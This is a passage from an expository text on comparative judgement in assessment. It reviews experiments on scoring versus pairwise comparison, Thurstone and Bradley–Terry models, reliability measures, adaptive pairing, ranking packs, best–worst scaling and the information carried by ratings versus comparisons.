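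The prediction has a mixed record. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that it holds when people detect a signal but sometimes fails when they have to tell two signals apart. Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, compared yes-no and forced-choice memory tests using a more elaborate model and found no difference in accuracy.

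Choosing between two items does not remove all bias either. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories in which people compared two stimuli shown one after the other. They found little evidence that the choices were unbiased, and their own experiment contradicted the √2 rule. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) also reanalyses published data and finds that accuracy often depends on whether the signal comes first or second. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* traces biases in such comparisons to earlier stimuli, much as in the identification experiments. An organiser can show each pair in one order to half the assessors and in the reverse order to the rest. A general preference for the first item then favours neither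 essay overall, although it still causes errors in individual choices.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people perceive better when they compare. They set seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid 100 people 20 cents each to do each task. The items were advertising taglines, circles whose area people had to estimate, paragraphs with spelling mistakes to count, photographs of people whose age they had to guess, distances between American cities, piano notes, and image-search results to judge for relevance. Everyone doing a task worked on the same items, except in the circle task, where each person saw different circles. The researchers randomly assigned people either to give a number for each item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with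 the larger value.

To make the two formats comparable, the researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, derived from scores | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
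| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in all seven tasks. If the two formats were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 128 times. The advantage ranged from two percentage points for taglines to 29 for city distances.

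Two equal scores don't show which item is larger, so Shah and colleagues counted each tie as half an error. This is fair to someone who cannot tell the items apart, since a guess would be wrong half the time, but less fair to someone who sees a small difference between two circles and rounds both answers to 30 per cent. If scorers were as accurate as comparers whenever their two answers differed, ties in 27 per cent of the pairs would explain the whole gap between scoring and comparing for circles, which seems possible. For city distances, ties would be needed in 88 per cent of the pairs, so rounding cannot be the main explanation there.

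Comparers finished every task sooner than scorers, but that doesn't mean that a single comparison takes less time than a single score. The times are medians for the whole task, and Shah and colleagues do not state how many pairs it contained. If each item appeared in only one pair, comparers gave half as many answers as scorers. On that assumption, they were faster per answer for spelling, ages and distances, about equally fast for piano notes, and slower for circles, taglines and search results. Comparers may also have saved so much time on spelling partly because they skimmed. Counting mistakes requires reading every word, but comparers could glance at both paragraphs and pick the worse one, and they were wrong 40 per cent of the time.

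Only taglines and search results involved judgements of quality, and their gaps were among the smallest. Neither had correct answers, so their "errors" are the proportion of answers that disagreed with each other, and some of that disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes.

### Why scores need not contain the comparison

The results show that comparisons can be more informative than scores. A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule this out. It states that no manipulation of data can add information about what the data measure, and anyone who has the scores can put them in order, but nobody can recover the scores from the order.

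The theorem is correct, but it applies only if people's comparisons match the order of their scores. Shah and colleagues found that they do not, since comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them and then ordering the scores. They conclude that people do not compare two items by first giving each a number. In the model, the error e_ij is smaller when the items are seen together. Comparisons do not necessarily contain more information overall, because they do not record the size of a difference.

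For three tasks, the researchers also tried to recover the true values. They repeatedly drew five comparers and five scorers at random and fitted a statistical model to each group's answers. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. For spelling, scores had a slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

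Some assessors score first and compare afterwards. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) observed ten experienced examiners who thought aloud while ranking physical education exam scripts, four at a time. Although they were told not to re-mark the scripts, seven consulted the mark scheme and three added up the marks. "So, it is a bit like actually marking it," one of them said. One examiner ranked the scripts purely by these totals and never compared them with each other. The data-processing argument is sound for that examiner, because the ranking added no information to the marks. The exam had many short questions, which probably encouraged this approach. Researchers have also reconstructed comparisons from exam marks, which are a better guide to how trained markers judge than the judgements of workers paid 20 cents.

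### The two dictionaries

Comparing can also change which item people think is better. In Hsee (1996), *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, 116 students imagined looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Some students saw both and named a price for each (*joint evaluation*), while others saw and priced only one (*separate evaluation*). The table also includes experiments with two job candidates and two CD players, which had similar results. For the CD players, a lower distortion figure means better sound.

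| Option | Price, joint | Price, separate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary: 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| Dictionary: 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| Programmer: 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player: 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | $228 | $212 |
| CD player: 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | $204 | $256 |

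In each pair, the option that got the higher price in joint evaluation got the lower price in separate evaluation. The evidence from the famous dictionary example is fairly weak, because the difference between the separate prices could easily be due to chance (p = 0.1). The differences in separate evaluation were much clearer for the programmers and CD players.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, so they base their price on the cover. When they see both dictionaries, they also consider the number of entries. To test this explanation, Hsee told some of the people judging CD players that distortion usually ranges from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. Among these people the reversal disappeared, and they gave the player with less distortion the higher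 price in both conditions, by $222 to $186 in joint evaluation and $222 to $177 in separate evaluation.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment even closer to marking, in which 294 students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar foreign exam, and some also learned the exam's average or its range.

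| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The range was 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Ratings of the best and worst applicants differed by less than a point when students had no background information. Knowing the range widened the gap to more than five points, although each student still saw only one applicant. People can therefore give informative absolute ratings if they know what good and bad look like. An examiner who has read thousands of essays already knows this and should gain less from comparing essays than a student seeing one for the first time.

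In some experiments, students who rated lectures without comparing them side by side gave higher ratings to lively lecturers who taught little than to duller ones who covered the material thoroughly. Marsh, whom Hsee and colleagues quote, suggested that students know from experience what a lively lecture is like but have no standard for how much content it should have. He predicted that students who compared two lectures would give more weight to content.

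Missing knowledge may not be the only cause of such reversals. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found across four studies that people average the information about an item when they judge it alone but add it up when they compare items. Adding a respectable job at a small credit union to a CV that lists Goldman Sachs therefore weakens the CV when an employer reads it alone, but strengthens it when the employer compares it with another. Similarly, a competent extra section could lower an essay's mark but help it win a comparison.

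Hsee's participants named prices in both conditions, so the only difference was whether they saw the items together or separately. The type of answer people are asked for also matters. Nowlis and Simonson showed people several products together and asked some to choose one and others to rate how likely they were to buy each. The choosers favoured cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while the raters favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. So if an organiser shows two items side by side and asks for a score for each, the scores may not agree with a direct choice.

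### Circular choices and third options

Scores always produce a consistent order, but pairwise choices may not: someone can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Amos Tversky demonstrated this in 1969 with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble after that had a prize 25 cents smaller and a chance of winning 1 in 24 higher, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Several people chose the larger prize whenever they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when they compared the first and last. Tversky had selected the eight participants from a group of 18 because an earlier session suggested they might choose this way, so the experiment does not show how common such inconsistency is.

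Assessors of essays could also have circular preferences. For example, three essays might get 7, 6 and 5 points for argument and 5, 6 and 7 for style. A marker might prefer the essay with the better argument, but go by style when the arguments differ by only one point. The second essay then beats the first and the third beats the second, both on style, but the first beats the third on argument. Hsee suggests that people generally compare two items feature by feature, but add up the features when they judge an item alone. A marker who added up the points would give each essay 12. A circle may also be just occasion noise. Someone choosing at random between three equally good essays will produce one a quarter of the time, so only repeated choices can show whether a circle is real.

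A third item can also change the choice between two others. In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto reported that people become more likely to choose one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. If a shop added a dictionary with 18,000 entries and a badly torn cover, the one with 20,000 entries might look more attractive. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that a third option also alters the reversals that Hsee studied. Showing only two items at a time keeps a third out of view, but assessors who rank four scripts, or pick the best and worst of a set, may be influenced by the other items.

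### Items that people will use alone

When people judge options differently side by side than separately, Hsee and colleagues think the side-by-side judgement is usually better. This is clearest when one option contains everything in the other and more. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, and a few broken ones. People who saw both preferred the larger set, which is plainly better because anyone can throw away the broken pieces.

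Separate judgements also go wrong when people compare each item only with others of its kind. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about the importance of two problems, multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing on coral reefs. When each person considered only one problem, the fishing received higher importance ratings, apparently because it is serious for an ecological problem while myeloma is relatively minor for a health problem. People who saw both judged the disease more important. Markers who read poems and stories separately could make a similar mistake if they judge each only by the standards of its own form.

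But comparison can exaggerate differences that nobody would otherwise notice. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop selling two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one attractive and the other ugly but very slightly better in sound. In the shop, customers can switch between the pairs, hear the difference and buy the ugly one. At home they hear only that pair, so they no longer notice the better sound, but they still see the ugly speakers every day. Surface features can also distract language models when they compare two answers.

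Side-by-side comparison makes judgements more accurate for features that matter whether or not anyone notices them. Missing entries make a dictionary less useful even if its owner never sees a bigger one, and a factual error in a report does harm even if no reader spots it. But a tiny difference in sound between two models of audio equipment matters only if the listener can hear it. If listeners will never hear the two models together, separate judgements better predict how much they will enjoy them.

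Seeing items side by side can change how highly people rate them, even when it doesn't change their ranking. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments in which Hsee and Leclerc tested products that were better or worse than a natural reference point, such as the average product. The better products looked more attractive when seen alone than when seen together, while the reverse was true of the worse ones. Two good products look less attractive together because people judge each against the other. Scores that assessors give to items in pairs may therefore underestimate the ratings people will give good items seen alone and overestimate those they will give poor ones.

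## Turning pairwise choices and rankings into a scale

Assessors who compare essays in pairs produce a list of winners and losers. To turn the list into scores, an organiser needs a model of how choices depend on quality. The standard models estimate the gap in quality between two essays from how inconsistently assessors choose between them. If assessors prefer A to B every time, A is better by some unknown amount. If they prefer A three times in four, the gap must be small enough for their errors to make them choose B a quarter of the time.

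### Two models of a choice

Thurstone's law of 1927 has five versions, of which Case V is the simplest. The assessor picks the item with the higher perceived quality, q_i + e_i. Case V assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ_e for every item. The difference between two errors, or *comparison noise*, then has a standard deviation of σ_e√2, and

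P(i beats h) = Φ((q_i − q_h) / (σ_e√2))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other standard model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. The *Bradley–Terry model* uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one:

P(i beats h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λ_i − λ_h)))

Here λ_i is the score of item i. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first item beats the second, measured in *logits*.

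Suppose A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with B. The odds are 15 to 5, so the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by ln 3 = 1.10 logits. In Thurstone's model, Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.67, so A is ahead by 0.67 standard deviations of the comparison noise. Both estimates are very uncertain with only 20 comparisons. The standard error of the logit estimate is √(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 2.1 logits. Over that interval, A's expected win rate ranges from 52 to 89 per cent.

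The choice of model rarely matters much. If B also beats C 15 times in 20, and nobody compares A with C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A would beat C 90 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's model 91 per cent. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, suggest that educational researchers may favour the Bradley–Terry model because it is a form of the Rasch model, which they already know.

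### Fitting scores to many pairs

With three or more items, a single set of scores rarely fits all the results exactly. Suppose assessors compare essays A, B and C, judging each pair 20 times. A beats B 15 times, B beats C 15 times, and A beats C 16 times. No set of scores reproduces all three results, because the first two each imply a gap of 1.10 logits, which would put A 2.20 logits above C, and A would then be expected to beat C 18 times.

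The usual solution is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. At those scores, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

w_i = Σ m_ih × P(i beats h)

where w_i is the number of times item i won, m_ih is the number of times assessors compared it with item h, and the sum runs over all the other items. In the example, A won 31 times, B 20 times and C 9 times.

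A short procedure finds the solution, although no formula gives it directly. The procedure uses strengths, π_i = e^(λ_i), because the probability that i beats h is then π_i / (π_i + π_h).

1. Give every item a strength of 1.
2. For each comparison that item i took part in, work out 1 / (π_i + π_h), and add up the results.
3. Divide item i's wins by that total to get its new strength.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing, then take logarithms.

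In the first round, each of A's 40 comparisons contributes a half, so A's new strength is 31/20 = 1.55. The table shows each strength divided by B's.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Final | 2.36 | 1 | 0.42 |

The logarithms of the final strengths are 0.86, 0 and −0.86. With these scores, A should beat B about 14 times and C about 17 times. A actually won 15 and 16 times, so the fitted scores match A's total of 31 wins but leave some error spread over the pairs.

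An item's score depends only on how often it won and which opponents it met. If every item meets a similar mix of opponents, counting wins should give much the same order. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalyses published studies and reports that raw scores lowered reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases.

### When the data give no finite scores

Adding 5 to every score changes neither the differences between scores nor the choices they predict. Software therefore sets the average score to zero by convention, and comparisons alone cannot show whether an average essay deserves to pass.

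The problem is more serious when the comparisons don't link all the items, as with Ben's pair and Ana's. Moving both items in one pair up or down the scale by the same amount wouldn't make the fit any worse. The *comparison graph*, which has a line between any two items that somebody has compared, is in two pieces.

Comparisons must link all the essays for the model to have finite scores, but that is not enough. When Eva prefers B to C, she completes the order A, B, C, D, yet the four essays still have no finite scores. A never lost, so raising its score always improves the fit, as does widening any other gap in the chain. When assessors never contradict each other, their choices give the order of the essays but not the distances between them.

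Ford proved in 1957 that a solution requires at least one item in each group to have beaten an item in the other, however the items are divided into two groups. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from each winner to the item it beat, the arrows must provide a path from any item to any other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes this condition as both necessary and sufficient for a unique solution, once a convention has fixed the shift. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Thurstone's model also has no solution when the condition fails.

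In practice the condition often fails because one item wins or loses every time. In a set of 150 exam essays that Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed, eight did so, although each essay had taken part in about 13 comparisons. The usual remedy is a *penalty*, which pulls extreme results slightly towards the middle. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, appears to use one that changes an item's wins from w to

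w + 0.3 × (1 − 2w/m)

where m is the number of comparisons the item took part in. An essay with 20 wins in 20 therefore counts as having won 19.7. If all its opponents had a score of zero, its own score would be ln(19.7/0.3) = 4.18 logits instead of infinity. The 0.3 is the default setting of a piece of software, and a different constant would give the best essay a different score. Its place at the top is much safer than its distance from the second essay.

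### Ties, circles and assessors who disagree

Most organisers don't allow ties, according to *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025). An assessor who sees no difference then has to guess. Repeated guesses split about evenly, so the model correctly estimates a small gap between the items. Organisers who allow ties can count each one as half a win for both items. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* covers extended models with one extra parameter for ties and another for the advantage of appearing first.

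Circular choices need no special treatment if they are errors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, all three essays get the same score. They also get the same score if each of those results occurs 20 times out of 20 because assessors weigh different features in different pairs. The model then predicts an even split in pairs where one essay always won. The scores look ordinary, so an organiser has to compare the predictions with the results to notice this.

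The models also make the strong assumption that each item has one true quality, and they treat both pattern disagreement and occasion noise as random error around it. A's 15 wins in 20 could come from 20 assessors who all slightly prefer A, five of whom chose B by mistake. They could also come from 15 assessors who firmly prefer A and five who firmly prefer B, all of whom would choose the same way next week. The models give the same scores in both cases. Kinnear and colleagues mention a "consensus assumption", that assessors generally agree on the order. When this is false, a score measures how popular an item is with the people who judged it.

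Disagreement also affects the unit of measurement. The scale expresses gaps relative to the noise, so the same essays appear closer together when assessors disagree more. A one-logit gap in one exercise therefore need not equal a one-logit gap in another. If the five assessors who prefer B judge the pair again, they add five more losses for A, which the model counts as new evidence even though they provide no new information.

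Careless assessors are easier to deal with. In the exam-essay data, the researchers excluded one examiner who agreed poorly with the others and spent an average of one second on each judgement. Crowd-BT, a more elaborate model from 2013, estimates each assessor's reliability together with the items' scores, and excludes people who seem to choose at random or always pick the wrong item. It did better than the ordinary model in a task where 624 people compared documents by reading difficulty. This approach is sensible when there is a right answer. With essays, someone who often disagrees with the majority may be careless or may have unusual taste, and an organiser who drops them treats both cases the same way.

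### How many comparisons are enough

A set of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Twenty essays make 190 pairs, 150 make 11,175, and 50,000, roughly the size of No More Marking's national assessments, make about 1.25 billion. Organisers therefore collect judgements on only a sample of the pairs. The simplest method is to choose pairs at random while making sure every item appears about equally often.

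To judge whether the sample is big enough, researchers mostly use *scale separation reliability* (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the scores that is real difference between items:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SSR is (SD² − MSE)/SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the average squared error is 0.8, SSR is (4 − 0.8)/4 = 0.8. Both SD and MSE come from the fitted model, so SSR depends on the model's assumptions. It can be too high when assessors disagree about what is good (*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, 2022).

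*Split-half reliability* relies less on the model. The researcher divides the assessors at random into two groups, fits separate scores to each group's choices, and correlates the two sets. After repeating this 100 times or more, the researcher reports the average or median correlation. This figure underestimates the reliability of the full exercise, because each set of scores uses only half the data. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, turns a correlation of ρ into 2ρ/(1 + ρ), so 0.70 becomes 0.82. The formula was designed for tests with many questions, and its use here is justified more by its good fit in practice than by theory.

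Kinnear and colleagues calculated both measures for 101 sets of comparisons from 41 papers and reports, about three quarters of them in education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. One set, with only nine novice assessors, had an SSR of 0.76 and a split-half reliability of 0.26. To test SSR more fairly, they split the assessors in each of the 64 sets without adaptive pairing, calculated SSR for one half, and correlated that half's scores with the other half's. When SSR was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. They therefore recommend an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

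They also recommend collecting ten comparisons for every item. For 100 essays, that means 1,000 comparisons, with each essay appearing in 20 because every comparison involves two essays. The rule is easy to misread because other researchers usually count appearances, as the table does.

| Source | Appearances per item | Comparisons for 100 items | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | 10–14 | 500–700 | SSR of 0.70 |
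| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | SSR of 0.80 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | SSR of 0.90 |
| *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* | 41 | 2,050 | SSR close to the true reliability |

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) bases its figures on 49 assessments. Its advice is compatible with that of Kinnear and colleagues because the two are meant to achieve different levels of reliability.

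The figure of 41 instead concerns the accuracy of SSR. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* simulated comparisons of items whose true quality was known, to find the point at which SSR would almost always be 0 to 0.10 below the true reliability. The figure is for the most demanding case, 20 items that differ little in quality, and narrowing the margin to 0.05 raises it to 72. The scores themselves may be good enough with far fewer comparisons, but the organiser can't be sure of that from SSR.

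Twenty appearances per item seems a reasonable default, though the evidence for that exact number is thin. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, sets with fewer than 20 appearances did not differ significantly in reliability from sets with 20 to 37. In their fitted line, SSR rises by only about 0.02 when the number of appearances doubles. This may understate the benefit, since organisers may collect more comparisons when judging is hard. Still, the small increase suggests that the material and the assessors matter a great deal. When members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, SSR stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 appearances per product, probably because people like different things.

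### Adaptive selection and inflated reliability

Choosing pairs at random wastes some effort, because a comparison between an excellent essay and a terrible one has a predictable result. *Adaptive* selection uses the results so far to pair items of similar quality, as a Swiss chess tournament does by matching players with similar numbers of wins. Alastair Pollitt, who proposed adaptive comparative judgement, argued that it gave high reliability from fewer comparisons.

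Adaptive selection of pairs inflates scale separation reliability (SSR). Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive selection can produce SSR values above 0.8 from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

To see why, imagine that assessors choose between essays by tossing a coin. Some essays will win more often than others, and the spread of wins will be about the same whether the pairs are random or adaptive. With adaptive pairs, though, a lucky essay has beaten other lucky essays rather than ordinary ones. Those opponents already had high scores, so the model gives the winner an even higher score. Unlucky essays get lower scores in the same way. SD grows faster than the standard errors, so SSR rises. Hamilton and Tawn point out that the fitting procedure gives the same scores for the same data however the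 pairs arose. Adaptive pairing increases the chance of getting data that lead to extreme scores.

Pollitt objected that such simulations did not resemble real judging. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore tried both methods on 150 real essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners compared adaptive pairs, and 16 others compared random pairs. Each essay appeared 13 or 14 times in each exercise. SSR was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones.

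The standard deviation of the scores was 4.65 logits in the adaptive exercise and 1.77 in the random one. With these figures, the SSR formula gives a typical error of about 0.8 logits for adaptive pairs and 0.9 for random pairs. The difference in reliability therefore comes almost entirely from the wider spread of the adaptive scores, and the evidence indicates that most of this spread was false. When Hamilton and Tawn combined all the comparisons, the standard deviation was only 1.52.

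The examiners had also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays, which let the researchers estimate how far the adaptive scale had stretched. After correcting for this, they put its reliability at 0.84. That is still higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have brought some real gain. In the external check, however, the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for another by the same pupil.

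The same pattern appears in the sets that Kinnear and colleagues collected. Among those with fewer than 52 appearances per item, SSR averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairs and 0.85 without. Digital Assess, which sells adaptive software, has made its method less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped investigating an adaptive method of its own.

Hamilton and Tawn think better statistical methods could make adaptive pairing workable. They refitted the GCSE data with several penalties to see which would bring the adaptive scores back to a believable spread.

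| Penalty | SD, adaptive pairs | SD, random pairs | SD, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite fit | 1.52 |
| Based on the share of comparisons won | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Imaginary results against every item, weaker | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary results against every item, stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The common penalty, based on the share of comparisons won, has little effect here because adaptive pairing matches strong essays with each other, so they win only a little more than half the time. The last two penalties work better. They add a small fraction of a win and a loss for each essay against every other essay, including those it was never compared with. However, the penalty strength that suits adaptive pairs compresses the scores from random pairs too much.

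Hamilton and Tawn prefer a correction by simulation. They treat the fitted scores as true, simulate the exercise with the same rule for choosing pairs, and fit new scores to the simulated results. The average amount by which the new scores overshoot the original ones estimates the bias, which they then subtract from the original scores. In tests with 100 items and 20 rounds of Swiss pairing, this removed nearly all the bias. The method requires the exact pairing rule, which nobody could supply for the GCSE essays. Until software does this automatically, random pairs are the safer choice for anyone who needs to report a reliability.

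### Ranking in packs

Another way to save effort is to show assessors more than two items at once. Ranking ten essays gives results for 45 pairs. In Walland (2022), *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, 15 GCSE examiners each judged 100 pairs of essays and eight packs of ten. Each examiner had 200 essays to look at in the pairs, which gave 100 results, and only 80 in the packs, which gave 360.

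The 360 results give less information than 360 independent comparisons would. In a ranking, once an examiner has put A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Misjudging one essay can affect the results of up to nine pairs. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the scores look more precise than they are.

An extension of the Bradley–Terry model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The assessor first picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three items,

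P(A, then B, then C) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + π_C) × π_B / (π_B + π_C)

This formula counts a ranking of three items as two choices instead of three comparisons. It also assumes that assessors work from the top down, which they may not do.

### Best–worst choices

A best–worst choice takes less work than a full ranking, yet with four items it gives the order of five of the six pairs, because the best item beats the other three and the middle two both beat the worst. In general, one best–worst choice from k items gives the order of 2k − 3 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. This share falls quickly as k grows, to seven of ten pairs for five items and 17 of 45 for ten, which helps to explain why researchers usually show four.

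An item's score is the number of times assessors picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared. Scores range from −1 to 1. This method doesn't account for the quality of the other items in each set, so it is fair only if every item appears with a varied mix of others.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with ratings on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers judged how positive or negative each term was. Some rated single terms from −4 to 4, with examples for the middle and both ends of the scale. Others saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. The researchers collected 20 answers per term in each format, 64,140 in all for each, and measured split-half reliability by correlating the rankings from the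 two halves of the answers.

| Terms | Best–worst | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best–worst choices were more reliable than ratings for every kind of term. The difference was small for single words and very large for phrases such as "nothing wrong", which are positive but contain a negative word. The ratings for these 83 phrases had almost no reliability and did not correlate with the best–worst scores. Workers who rated the same term twice, minutes or days apart, gave a different number 37 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 1.27 points in those cases.

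With only three answers per term, best–worst choices were as reliable as ratings with ten. That is 70 per cent fewer answers, but each best–worst answer covers four terms, so workers read each term 12 times, compared with ten for the ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort each format takes. Four words take only a moment to read, so best–worst choices probably do save effort for a list of words. For essays, where reading takes most of the time, the same figures would imply no saving.

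Later tests have mostly favoured best–worst scaling, though its advantage was smaller in some respects. Psycholinguists who compared formats for judging words found that best–worst scores usually predicted other data better and that the method needed fewer answers. They also saw signs that the formats measure somewhat different things. In *Best-Worst Scaling Improves Measurement of First Impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) measured impressions of faces with both best–worst scaling and ratings, and found that the group's best–worst scores correlated almost perfectly with its average ratings. Ratings may therefore give nearly the same result when many people judge the same items and only the average matters.

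## How much information a score carries that a comparison lacks

Unlike a comparison, a pair of scores records how much better one item is than the other. This information is useful only if the numbers mean roughly the same thing to different assessors. Suppose first that they do, so that scores differ from true quality only by random error.

### Two items of similar quality

Let δ be the difference in quality between two items, σ_c the standard deviation of the error in one rating, and σ_o the standard deviation of the noise in one comparison. As in Thurstone's model, the better item wins a comparison with probability Φ(δ/σ_o). Statisticians measure the *information* I in a judgement by the precision that many such judgements give, and the best estimate from J of them has a variance of about 1/(J × I).

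One rating of each item gives an estimate of δ with a variance of 2σ_c², so the two ratings together carry information

1 / (2σ_c²)

A comparison has only two outcomes. If the first item wins with probability p, the information about δ is the square of the rate at which p changes with δ, divided by p(1 − p). For two items of almost equal quality, p is ½ and changes at a rate of 1/(σ_o√(2π)), so one comparison carries

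2 / (πσ_o²)

Now suppose that comparing does not sharpen perception. The assessor forms the same two impressions as before and reports only which is higher, so σ_o² = 2σ_c². The comparison then carries 1/(πσ_c²), which is 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the information in the two ratings. The other 36 per cent is lost because the comparison does not record how far apart the two impressions were.

The loss appears only when several people judge the same pair. Suppose the better of two essays wins 60 per cent of comparisons. With one assessor, either method puts it first 60 per cent of the time. With 25 assessors, the average ratings put it first 90 per cent of the time, and a majority of comparisons puts it first 85 per cent of the time. Matching the accuracy of the 25 raters would take about 39 people comparing the essays, which is π/2 times as many.

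If seeing the items together does sharpen perception, σ_o² is smaller than 2σ_c² and the comparison may come out ahead. It carries more information than the two ratings when

σ_o² < (4/π)σ_c² ≈ 1.27σ_c²

Comparisons are therefore more informative than scores only if viewing the items side by side removes more than a third of the noise variance. A smaller reduction makes the comparisons more accurate than the order of the scores but still less informative than the scores themselves.

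### Items further apart

The figure of 64 per cent applies to items of nearly equal quality, and it falls as the difference in quality grows. The table is again based on the assumption that σ_o² = 2σ_c².

| Gap between the items | Better item wins | Information, as a share of two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.5σ_o | 69% | 58% |
| 1σ_o | 84% | 44% |
| 1.5σ_o | 93% | 27% |
| 2σ_o | 98% | 13% |
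| 3σ_o | 99.9% | 1.5% |

A comparison between items two σ_o apart carries about a fifth of the information of a comparison between equally good items, because the result is nearly certain in advance. Rating each item separately gives the same amount of information however far apart they are, as long as both fall within the scale's range.

More accurate assessors can make comparisons less informative about the size of the gap between two items. For a given gap, comparisons reveal most when the better item wins about 94 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, greater accuracy makes the results too predictable to reveal as much. So once two items differ by more than about 1.1σ_c, no comparison, however accurate, reveals as much about the size of the gap as one rating of each item.

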